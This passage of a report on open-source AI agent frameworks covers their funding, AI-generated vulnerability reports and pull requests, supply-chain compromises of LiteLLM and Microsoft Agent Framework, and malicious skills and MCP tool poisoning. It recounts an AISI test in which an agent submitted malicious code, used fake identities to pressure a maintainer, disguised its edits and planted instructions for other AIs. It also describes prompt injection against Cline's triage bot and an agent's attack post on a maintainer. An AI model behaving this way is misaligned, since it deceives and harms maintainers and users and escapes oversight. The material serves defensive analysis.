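| Public money | Yes, if that is the programme's purpose | Depends on budgets and elections | Choice of projects, some sway over standards |
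| Acquisition | If the buyer wants the project | The buyer can drop it | Full control |

The same companies are behind several of these funding sources, so a project that draws on more than one may be less secure than it looks. Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all employ their own framework teams, hold Platinum seats and contributed to the $12.5 million in security grants. OpenAI and Microsoft also support OpenClaw. In a bad year for the AI business, these companies might cut several kinds of support at once, and venture capital would probably become scarce too.

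### Should governments pay more?

The main argument for public money is that it wouldn't necessarily fall when industry funding does. A public agency can also pay for work that helps everyone a little, including people who never installed the software but could be harmed by its faults, even if no company gains much from it. The agency doesn't need the framework to favour a particular model. The sums are small by government standards. With €5 million a year, an agency could pay 25 engineers €200,000 each, and if each looked after four small packages, together they would maintain 100.

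There are also good arguments against government funding. Companies that profit from agents can easily afford to maintain the frameworks, and some might stop paying if a government offered to do it. Taxpayers in one country would be paying for software that the whole world uses, so every government has a reason to wait for another to go first. Officials may also choose the wrong projects to fund. Agent projects change so fast that the code described in an application could be gone by the time the money arrives. A government may also have mixed motives, since its intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep a security flaw secret.

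The worry that public money will replace private money is strongest for the big frameworks, which companies already compete to fund. It is much weaker for small dependencies, package registries and shared security tests, which sponsors tend to neglect. Public money would do the most good there, ideally through multi-year contracts with people who already maintain the code. An agency could also require companies that use a package heavily to match part of its spending on that package, which would make it harder for them to leave the cost to taxpayers.

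## Maintenance when AI writes the reports and the patches

Funding pays for maintainers' time, and at many projects they spent much more of it in 2026 reading security reports and pull requests written by AI tools. Some of these are valuable, but maintainers have to work out which ones.

### From a security report to a fix

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, the data-transfer tool that the German government has helped fund, and he publishes a lot about how it handles security. His account of the work in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) comes to roughly four steps:

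1. Check whether the claimed flaw exists.
2. Decide whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or documented behaviour, and how serious it is.
3. Write a patch and work out when the flaw entered the code.
4. Write a security advisory, which tells users what is wrong and which versions it affects, and publish it with the corrected release.

AI has made the first step easier, because reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw. It also helps with the third step, since some of the patches it suggests are almost exactly right, though most need a lot of human work.

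The second step still depends on people. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing, but only five were security problems. Many AI findings depend on combinations of options that hardly anyone would use, and recognising that takes some knowledge of how people use the software.

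The label matters because, for each official vulnerability, the maintainers have to write an advisory and users have to install an update. Curl's maintainers can't avoid this work by dismissing every minor flaw, because if they refuse a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one.

### OpenClaw's 1,309 advisories

OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and the remaining 28 were presumably still open. Reports marked critical were much less reliable than the rest. According to OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project published 14 of the 109 critical reports and closed the other 95 as invalid. It published 43% of the reports not marked critical.

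That is about 12 reports a day. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) that a popular project would normally get two or three a week. He also described a maintainer spending two to eight hours on a report. At that rate, OpenClaw's reports would have required roughly 24 to 95 hours of work a day, or between 4 and 17 full-time employees. The OpenClaw Foundation started with six engineers, who also had other work.

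This illustration is at the upper end of the range. Robinson's hours apply to reports that somebody has to investigate, but a maintainer who has seen the same mistaken claim forty times can close it in minutes. If each invalid report took 15 minutes and the other 563 took two to eight hours each, the load would fall to between 12 and 43 hours a day. AI tools that sort the reports would reduce it further.

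OpenClaw closes bad reports quickly by citing a written trust model, which sets out what the software is supposed to protect against. The trust model assumes one trusted person per agent, so a report that "the agent runs commands" describes intended behavior. A report that a command ran without the approval its owner required would describe a real flaw, and OpenClaw has fixed mistakes in its approval checks.

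Deciding which reports are valid also takes judgement, and an invalid report can still describe something harmful. Suppose three employees at the small firm can all message the invoice agent. Under OpenClaw's trust model, each can use all of the agent's tools, including the mailbox. OpenClaw's maintainers would close a report about this as invalid, and they advise giving separate agents to people who don't trust each other. The design is defensible, but the firm's owner may not know about it.

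Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenClaw rejected the right reports, so its figures rest on its own judgment. The project receives reports through GitHub, which offered no way to publish rejected ones when Stenberg tried the same system in February 2026. *curl security moves again* (2026) gives this as one of his reasons for leaving the system, since curl publishes every report once it has dealt with it. Steinberger writes that the number of new reports to OpenClaw has since dropped significantly, and he credits work to make the software safer.

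### Curl ends its bounty

Curl introduced a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a real flaw, in 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, and he hoped that removing the money would stop people from submitting whatever a chatbot had given them. Curl took reports through GitHub for a month, then returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, without offering rewards.

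The junk reports stopped, but by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Ending the bounty didn't reduce the volume for long. It probably wasn't the main reason quality improved either, because people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Better AI models are a likelier explanation.

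Valid reports burden a small team more than invalid ones because the team has to fix the flaws they describe. Doubling the number of reports and at least tripling the share that describe real flaws gives the team at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. In May, Stenberg wrote that reports took up almost all his working days and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

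Curl then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, and the maintainers returned to features they had neglected. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no companies signed up for support because they were worried about it.

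A break like curl's in July would be riskier for an agent framework. Before the break, curl had gone more than two years without publishing a flaw above medium severity, whereas OpenClaw published 14 critical ones in less than four months. Attackers can use the same AI tools as researchers, and they would keep looking for flaws during a break.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public and has kept only serious ones private until it has a fix. Anyone can now help assess the public reports or write patches, but attackers can also read the reports, possibly weeks before users get the corrected release. Stenberg acknowledges this risk and accepts it because these flaws do limited damage. He describes the key maintainers as "brought to the brink of what we can muster", so keeping every report private may have meant slower fixes for all flaws.

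Ignoring AI-written reports would be worse. AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In September, the Anthropic scanner that later mislabelled so many bugs found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under unusual conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

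### From a pull request to a merge

At OpenClaw, AI also reads proposed code changes first. Reece (2026) quotes a post in which Steinberger describes running about 100 copies of Codex in the cloud, "reviewing every PR, every issue". The project's triage bot, ClawSweeper, writes a report on each item and posts a public comment. It can close an item if it is highly confident and the project's policy allows it, but its finding that a change is ready is not permission to merge it.

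Maintainers then have to decide whether the project should contain the change at all. Armin Ronacher, who works on Pi, the framework OpenClaw is built on, gives an example in *Building Pi With Pi* (2026). Pi saves each session in a log. When a damaged log crashes the program, an agent tends to make the program tolerate damaged logs, then adds a fallback and a test for it. Each addition may work, but the right fix is usually to stop Pi from writing damaged logs. A reviewer who checks only whether the patch stops the crash would miss that.

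*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, of which 71.5% were merged. The share ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex. This gap may overstate how much better Codex is, because at least half of its resolved pull requests received a decision in under an hour. In many cases, the person who asked for the change probably also accepted it.

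A comparison within the same projects is more informative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 247 fixes by agents and 128 by people, all meant to make software run faster or use fewer resources:

| | Agents' fixes | People's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
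| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

These figures imply that projects merged about 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the people's. But more than half of that gap comes from the unapproved changes in the last row. Human authors mostly merged these themselves, which they could do only because the project already trusted them. The overall merge rates therefore exaggerate how much worse reviewers think the agents' code is, although reviewers did approve it less often.

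In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most for merging, for both people and agents. But trust in the submitter can't be the whole explanation, because a study by Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than human ones from the same developers in the same projects.

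A rejection does not always mean the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected agent changes by hand and, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the usual causes included duplicates, failed tests and reviewers who never finished. Some merged changes also depended on human work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 pull requests by hand, found that reviewers sometimes add their own commits before accepting an agent's work. OpenClaw's maintainers do this routinely.

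Much of the reviewing is now automated too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests. Of those pull requests, 58% were reviewed only by AI, 8% only by people and 34% by both. So about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. The share that people actually reviewed is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

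### Gates and newcomers

Some projects now limit who can submit issues and pull requests. According to Pi's contributing guide, the project automatically closes every issue and pull request from a new contributor. Maintainers look through the closed issues daily and reopen the worthwhile ones. If an issue impresses them, they reply with a short code word that exempts the contributor's future issues, or both issues and pull requests, from automatic closing. The reason given in an earlier version of the guide was that "AI makes it trivial to generate plausible-looking but low-quality contributions". Pi allows AI-written code, but contributors must understand it and be able to explain it.

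Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outside the company over 90 days, of which the gate closed 2,504. Maintainers eventually merged 60 of the 714 pull requests it closed, or 8%. They acted on closed issues more often, and in total they reopened or acted on 26% of everything the gate closed, about 650 items. The gate would have discarded those items without the daily human check, so it saves time mainly by letting maintainers choose when to look and whom to answer.

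Some of the low-quality submissions came from OpenClaw agents, so Pi's maintainers were spending time on spam from a product built on their own framework. The people running those agents sometimes didn't know the agents had filed anything.

OpenClaw itself has stayed more open, though some contributors submitted hundreds of pull requests at once. Its chief architect, Vincent Koc, told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time changes the project merged came from people who aren't developers. They had a specific problem, got an agent to write a fix, and finished it with a maintainer's help. Most of them could not have contributed code a few years ago. Under Pi's rules they could still take part, but they would first have to describe the problem convincingly.

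Some evidence suggests that AI helps newcomers more generally. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), contributors who had not previously owned any of a project's code got 84.8% of their AI-assisted pull requests merged, compared with 78.4% of those written without AI. For the most established contributors, the figures were 73.2% with AI and 89.7% without. Those who used AI may have picked different tasks, so these figures don't show that AI caused the differences.

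More merged changes don't necessarily produce more maintainers. Many projects label a few easy tasks as "good first issues" so that beginners can learn the code. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, asks people not to use AI on these, because a maintainer could have used the AI themselves. If the contributor learns nothing and never returns, the change may well be what Eghbal calls extractive.

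Projects can ask for evidence that is harder to fake than fluent prose. Steinberger likes contributors to include the transcript of their conversation with the agent and screenshots showing that they tested the result. Ronacher wants bug reports to include the command, what the person expected, what happened instead, and the exact error. He would rather have no diagnosis than an AI's confident guess.

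### When a triage tool believes what it reads

Ronacher refuses guesses in issue reports because Pi's maintainers investigate issues with their own agent, which treats a wrong diagnosis in a report as evidence. They explicitly tell the agent not to trust any analysis in the report, but this only partly works. Nobody in these cases is trying to deceive the agent, but an attacker could use the same weakness for prompt injection.

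In February 2026, the developers of the coding agent Cline learned that attackers could exploit the AI model they had set up two months earlier to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the model could run commands while reading it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an attacker could therefore write an issue that got the model to run commands of the attacker's choosing. The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared some storage with the job that published releases, which gave an attacker a route to the publishing tokens.

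Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the AI sorting within half an hour. But the team deleted the wrong token while replacing its tokens. On 17 February somebody used the one that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed up for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking, but did nothing malicious.

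AI made the break-in possible, and people made it worse by leaving a competent researcher's correct report unanswered for 39 days. Cline has not explained the delay, but other projects risk overlooking reports like this among hundreds of bad ones. An AI tool that could only read issues and suggest labels might have helped someone at Cline notice this one.

Cline now says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. That removes the worst outcome, but a misleading report could still cause a bot to rank it too high or a real report too low, so someone has to review what the bot sets aside. Cline also switched to publishing without long-lived tokens.

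### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also built Inspect, was testing how well AI models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

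In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

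Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty instruction led it to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The institute also can't yet say when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often a publicly available model would do this, but it shows that a model can keep up such an attempt for days and adapt when someone objects.

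The institute writes that the attempt failed because of "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". An AI reviewer might not have been an adequate substitute for a human, since the agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems would read them. Crude signs of reputation would have helped even less. OpenClaw used to award badges for merged pull requests, and people copied other contributors' work to earn them.

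Agents also put pressure on maintainers outside tests. In February, according to Axios, an AI agent allegedly published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its contribution. The agent apologised the next day. A volunteer with a full queue could easily give in when several apparently different people demand an answer.

A project can make this harder by requiring two known maintainers to approve any change to its permissions or release process. Fake accounts can't satisfy that rule, however many join the discussion, but each approval takes the time of two maintainers instead of one.

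## How flaws and malicious releases spread through dependencies

Requiring two maintainers to approve a change protects the code in a project's repository. But most users install from a registry such as PyPI, where an attacker with a stolen token can publish a release without that review. Attackers published malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM in March 2026 and of Microsoft Agent Framework in November.

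### From a stolen token to somebody's machine

An attack of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. The attacker steals a project's publishing token, often from its build system.
2. The attacker adds a few lines to a genuine release, gives it the next version number and uploads it. PyPI accepts the upload because the token is valid.
3. Somebody runs the usual install command, or a build system does so automatically. The installer picks the newest version it is allowed to use, which is now the attacker's.
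4. The added code runs. Python processes files ending in .pth whenever it starts, and such a file can contain a line of code. An attacker who includes one doesn't have to wait for the developer's program to use the package.
5. The code collects passwords, tokens and keys and sends them to the attacker. If they include another project's publishing token, the attacker can go back to step 2 with that project.

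The victim may never have heard of the package. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists CrewAI and the coding agent OpenHands among several tools that could bring in LiteLLM as a dependency. The developer of the invoice agent could therefore end up with LiteLLM just by installing CrewAI.

A package's rules determine which versions of a dependency the installer may pick. Framework developers usually keep these rules loose to avoid conflicts. If one package requires exactly LiteLLM 1.80 and another requires exactly 1.81, nobody can install both in the same program. But rules that accept future versions also let the installer pick a version published by an attacker.

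### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. SOCRadar reports that an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole one of Trivy's access tokens in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials but left some access open, and a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to release a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March.

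LiteLLM ran Trivy as a safety check in its build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three mistakes that made this dangerous: the build system did not pin Trivy's version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials where every step could read them. Trivy only needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it could therefore also read the credentials for publishing it.

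The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a .pth file that ran malicious code whenever Python started.

A bug in the second version made it start a new copy of Python, which triggered the .pth file again and started another copy, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) describes this happening to one of the company's engineers, who had not installed LiteLLM deliberately. An MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had pulled it in. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and to LiteLLM's maintainers. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and somebody using the owner's account closed it. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

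FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* looks at how many other packages were exposed. It found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency, and sorted them by the versions they accept:

| Rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum version above the malicious ones | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum version below the malicious ones | 74 | No |
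| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

2,054 of the packages, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions. People may not have installed all of these packages that morning, and many are probably little used. But FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies. If a framework accepted the malicious versions, everything built on it could receive them too.

### How many people it reached

FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions over 46 minutes in PyPI's public logs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. But PyPI's incident report (2026) says the exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

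These accounts conflict, mostly over when the exposure ended. PyPI puts the first report of malware at about 11:58, half an hour after FutureSearch says PyPI blocked the packages. PyPI's timing is probably the most reliable because PyPI did the blocking. The download rates are fairly similar, at about 1,020 a minute in FutureSearch's count and 780 in PyPI's. A firm that checked only the first 40 minutes of its build logs could have missed an infection. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check everything up to 16:00.

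The number of downloads can differ from the number of infections, partly because build systems often download the same package repeatedly. FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, which could harm only users who loaded the proxy server. It treats each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through pip, Python's standard installer, as a separate environment where the malware ran. Many of these were probably temporary build machines, several of them belonging to the same company. The count can also be too low, because a company that saves one download in an internal store may install it on hundreds of machines.

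The first large victim to come forward was Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, noted that AstraZeneca and Databricks had not confirmed claims that they were also victims.

In August, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reported a much larger estimate, from the security company CloudSEK, of more than 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK also counted more than 430,000 build pipelines and named Nvidia and Samsung among those potentially affected. It said the figures were a reconstruction of who had been exposed and still needed independent verification.

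Most of those organisations were probably not exposed through LiteLLM. SOCRadar, which also sells security services, examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) first appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions did not yet exist. Their data must have leaked earlier in the campaign, most likely through Trivy. At most, the other 103 were first exposed through LiteLLM. The total number of LiteLLM victims could be higher, because the records come from build systems and could miss developers' laptops, and some organisations exposed earlier may have been hit again through LiteLLM.

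SOCRadar cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, that attackers also used the Trivy stage to break into a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

### Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November 2026

The malicious version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's package appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC, 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (McCarthy, Piper and Read, 2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) cites another company's timings, which put the removal ten minutes earlier. It also reports that the second upload came after somebody had reverted the first, which means the attacker could still publish after the first bad release was removed.

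The attacker changed only the meta-package, a small package that mainly installs the framework's other parts. The malicious versions still installed the genuine core of the framework, so agents kept working and no crash revealed the attack. Both versions used a .pth file. The malicious code searched for Azure credentials in particular and looked through the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also tried to obtain new credentials by asking Azure for the short-lived identity tokens that cloud services issue to programs so they don't need a stored password. At least one of these requests was malformed and would have failed, according to research by the security company JFrog, cited by KBY Technologies.

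The attacker collected the stolen data through a free public service that accepts at most 100 requests per address. McCarthy, Piper and Read confirmed that the service captured no more than 50 requests. The number of affected machines could be lower, since the code could send data again each time somebody restarted Python, or higher, since the service may have rejected some requests. Even one captured request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

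Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got in. McCarthy, Piper and Read found no matching release in Microsoft's repository, and version 1.26.1 lacked the source archive and the matching core package that normally accompany a release. They conclude that somebody may have built version 1.26.1 elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. Earlier in the year, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to upload durabletask, another Microsoft package, in the same way. According to StepSecurity, the attacker used the same contributor's account again on 5 June to put malicious code in the repository. Wiz has not linked the two cases.

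Microsoft published a statement eight days after the attack. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirms the unauthorised uploads without giving their cause, and says that the repository itself did not contain the malicious code. He tells anyone who installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

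Microsoft also closed the framework's GitHub repository as a precaution. Le Monde Informatique (2026) reported on 1 December that the company still had no date for reopening it. People can keep using their existing copies, but for now they can't follow development or propose changes there. Taylor advises users to stay on version 1.26.0 until further notice. If an ordinary flaw is found in that version while the repository is closed, users will have to wait for Microsoft or patch their own copies. The licence allows them to patch, but few users of a framework know its code well enough to do so.

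### Why LiteLLM was so much worse

A simple estimate explains most of the difference between the two attacks. The number of malicious downloads is roughly

r × t × u,

where r is the package's normal number of downloads per minute, t is the exposure in minutes, and u is the share of downloads that take the newest version.

LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. PyPI calculates from the attack data that 40–50% of downloads were of the newest version. At 45%, 152 minutes of exposure would give about 116,000 malicious downloads. This is close to PyPI's count, which is expected because the percentage comes from the same data.

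Microsoft's package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, which is roughly 220 in 55 minutes across all versions. If the same 45% took the newest version, about 100 of those downloads would have been malicious. The maximum of 50 captured requests is reasonably consistent with this estimate. Even on FutureSearch's lower count, LiteLLM had more than 200 times as many malicious downloads as Microsoft's package would have had downloads of any version in those 55 minutes.

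Faster removal helps, but it can't make a very popular package safe. If PyPI had blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within ten minutes, there would still have been about 7,700 downloads, far more than in the whole Microsoft attack. An attack can also do serious damage with only a few victims. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a malicious code editor extension that was available for about 18 minutes in 2026 and led to the theft of roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

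### Ordinary flaws take the opposite route

A malicious release makes the newest version dangerous while the old one remains safe, whereas an ordinary flaw is usually in the old version and fixed in the new one. A user who never updates therefore avoids new malicious releases but keeps the ordinary flaws.

A fix also has to go through several projects before it reaches users. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the library that the invoice agent uses to extract text from PDF files. After the library's maintainers release a corrected version, the framework has to accept it, and then the developer has to install it and rebuild the agent. The 209 packages that required one exact version of LiteLLM protected their users in March. But if LiteLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw in it the following week, those users couldn't install the fix without a version conflict until each package's maintainers changed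 the required version. Forks can take even longer, because someone has to apply the fix to each copy.

Boysel counts about 9,200 unpatched known vulnerabilities (CVEs) in the Agentic AI Foundation's 116 tracked projects in June 2026, about 2.6 times as many as in December 2025. Projects in the framework layer had an average of about 137 each and accounted for nearly half of the total.

Boysel links the rise to the spread of automated scanning. A flaw enters the count only after somebody finds it, so a 2.6-fold rise in six months doesn't mean that the software became 2.6 times as dangerous. Suppose scanners find 40 flaws a month in a framework and its maintainers fix 40, so the backlog stays level. If better scanners then find 100 a month and the maintainers fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, even though the maintainers are fixing flaws faster than before.

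Dependencies can inflate the total further. If thirty frameworks use the same faulty PDF library, a sum across projects may count its flaw thirty times, even if some never use the faulty part. The total also doesn't distinguish a flaw that lets a stranger take over the machine from one that slows it down in rare circumstances.

The backlog is still a problem, because attackers can learn from a published CVE where to look. The figures show that people are finding flaws faster than they are fixing them, but give much less indication of how many of the 9,200 an attacker could use against an agent.

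### What the defences would have stopped

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and stopped relying on stored PyPI tokens. In October attackers got through the new system. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces this to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a master key for its internal AI agents. The company deleted the file containing the key but never cancelled the key.

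An attacker gained access to LiteLLM's repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) says that the project's own release pipeline then published a malicious version on 21 October. It was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

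The October attack makes a useful third test, because four common defences fare differently against it:

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft, November | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with an existing lock file | Protects the user | Protects the user | Protects the user | Fixes don't arrive automatically |
| Waiting three days before installing new versions | Protects the user | Protects the user | Protects the user | Fixes arrive late unless exempted |
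| Publishing without stored tokens | Would probably have blocked the upload | Didn't block it | Unclear without a confirmed cause | The project has to secure its build system |
| Signed build records | Would have been missing | Would probably have looked genuine | Would have been missing after a direct upload | Somebody has to check them |

**Pinning** works best with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones, and a checksum for each package. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a package's contents that lets the installer detect a swapped file. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with everything it needs, was safe in March because its dependencies were pinned. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the attackers also published malicious container images in October, so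 only people who stayed on an older image were safe.

A lock file protects a framework developer's own builds, but not people who install the framework from PyPI, because their installers follow the framework's looser version rules. Pinning also works only if the pinned reference can't change. When TeamPCP took over Trivy, it redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the tool's GitHub component to malicious code. A project that had pinned one of those labels would have run the malicious version anyway. PyPI recommends pinning such tools to the fingerprint of a particular commit.

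**A waiting period** makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. The malicious releases in all three attacks were gone within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting to install the fix gives them more time. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies automatically, skip the wait for security updates. This removes much of the added risk when a flaw has a published advisory, but doesn't help when maintainers fix a flaw without publishing one.

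Waiting to install new releases is also a form of free riding. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because somebody had installed it straight away. If everyone waited three days, nobody's machine would crash on the first day and reveal the malware, so discovery would depend entirely on researchers who scan new packages. They catch a lot, and waiting makes sense for an individual firm, but if every firm waits, the delay protects them only if those researchers find the malware in that time.

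FutureSearch argues that **publishing without stored tokens**, which PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, would have prevented the March attack because the attackers would have had no long-lived PyPI token to steal. That is probably right if the scanner could not have started a release itself, but this isn't certain because LiteLLM ran every step in one environment at the time. The company now runs tests, security scans and releases in separate environments, which may matter as much as publishing without a stored token.

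In October the attackers didn't need to steal a publishing token because they controlled the system that requested one. Requiring a second person to approve each release should help, but only if the approval needs something that the first person's credentials can't provide, such as a physical security key. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Attackers are also adapting to short-lived tokens. The second malicious Microsoft release tried to request them from inside GitHub's build system, where they could sometimes be exchanged for access to Azure.

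A signed build record, or attestation, shows which build system made a package and from which version of the code. Neither of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March had a matching release in the repository, so a check for a valid record would have exposed them immediately. The tools are free, but an installer that doesn't check for records will still install a package without one. A signature also only proves where a package came from, so if attackers control the official build system, their code will be signed too.

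PyPI can protect people who have adopted none of these measures. In March, PyPI took 72 minutes from the first report to block the LiteLLM packages, nearly half of the total exposure time. The packages were being downloaded about 780 times a minute, so an immediate block would have prevented some 56,000 downloads. PyPI can now block a package automatically when enough trusted researchers report it. Alpha-Omega's grants pay for both of the security specialists who handled the March attacks at PyPI.

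## How skills and tool connectors bring in untrusted code

Anyone can publish a skill or an MCP server under their own name, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a publishing token if people will install his work willingly. An agent that uses a published skill or server takes in instructions, and often code, from a stranger.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, describe a typical skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents, but many skills are only text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, in March 2026 and found executable code in 44% of them.

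### How a skill takes effect

Suppose the small firm installs a skill for naming invoice files. Going by Li and colleagues' account and that of Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, the agent would use it roughly like this:

1. The model sees the skill's description. When an invoice arrives, it decides that the skill would help.
2. The framework loads the full instructions into the conversation.
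3. The model follows them, filling in details such as the supplier's name, and the framework runs the commands they call for on the firm's computer, with the user's privileges.

The skill's last instruction could be to upload each invoice to an outside address "for validation". Yang and colleagues give a similar example with a skill that summarises spreadsheets. The agent can already read the file and use the network, so the theft needs no malware and a virus scanner has no program to examine. This resembles prompt injection, but the owner installed the text on purpose, so the model has good reason to follow it.

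MCP servers carry the same risk in their tool descriptions, which the model reads whether or not it uses the tool. A server's author can hide instructions in a description, an attack that *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) calls tool poisoning.

An MCP server that runs on the user's machine can use the user's credentials, files and network access. A remote server can't read the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends, and its owner can change it without the user installing anything.

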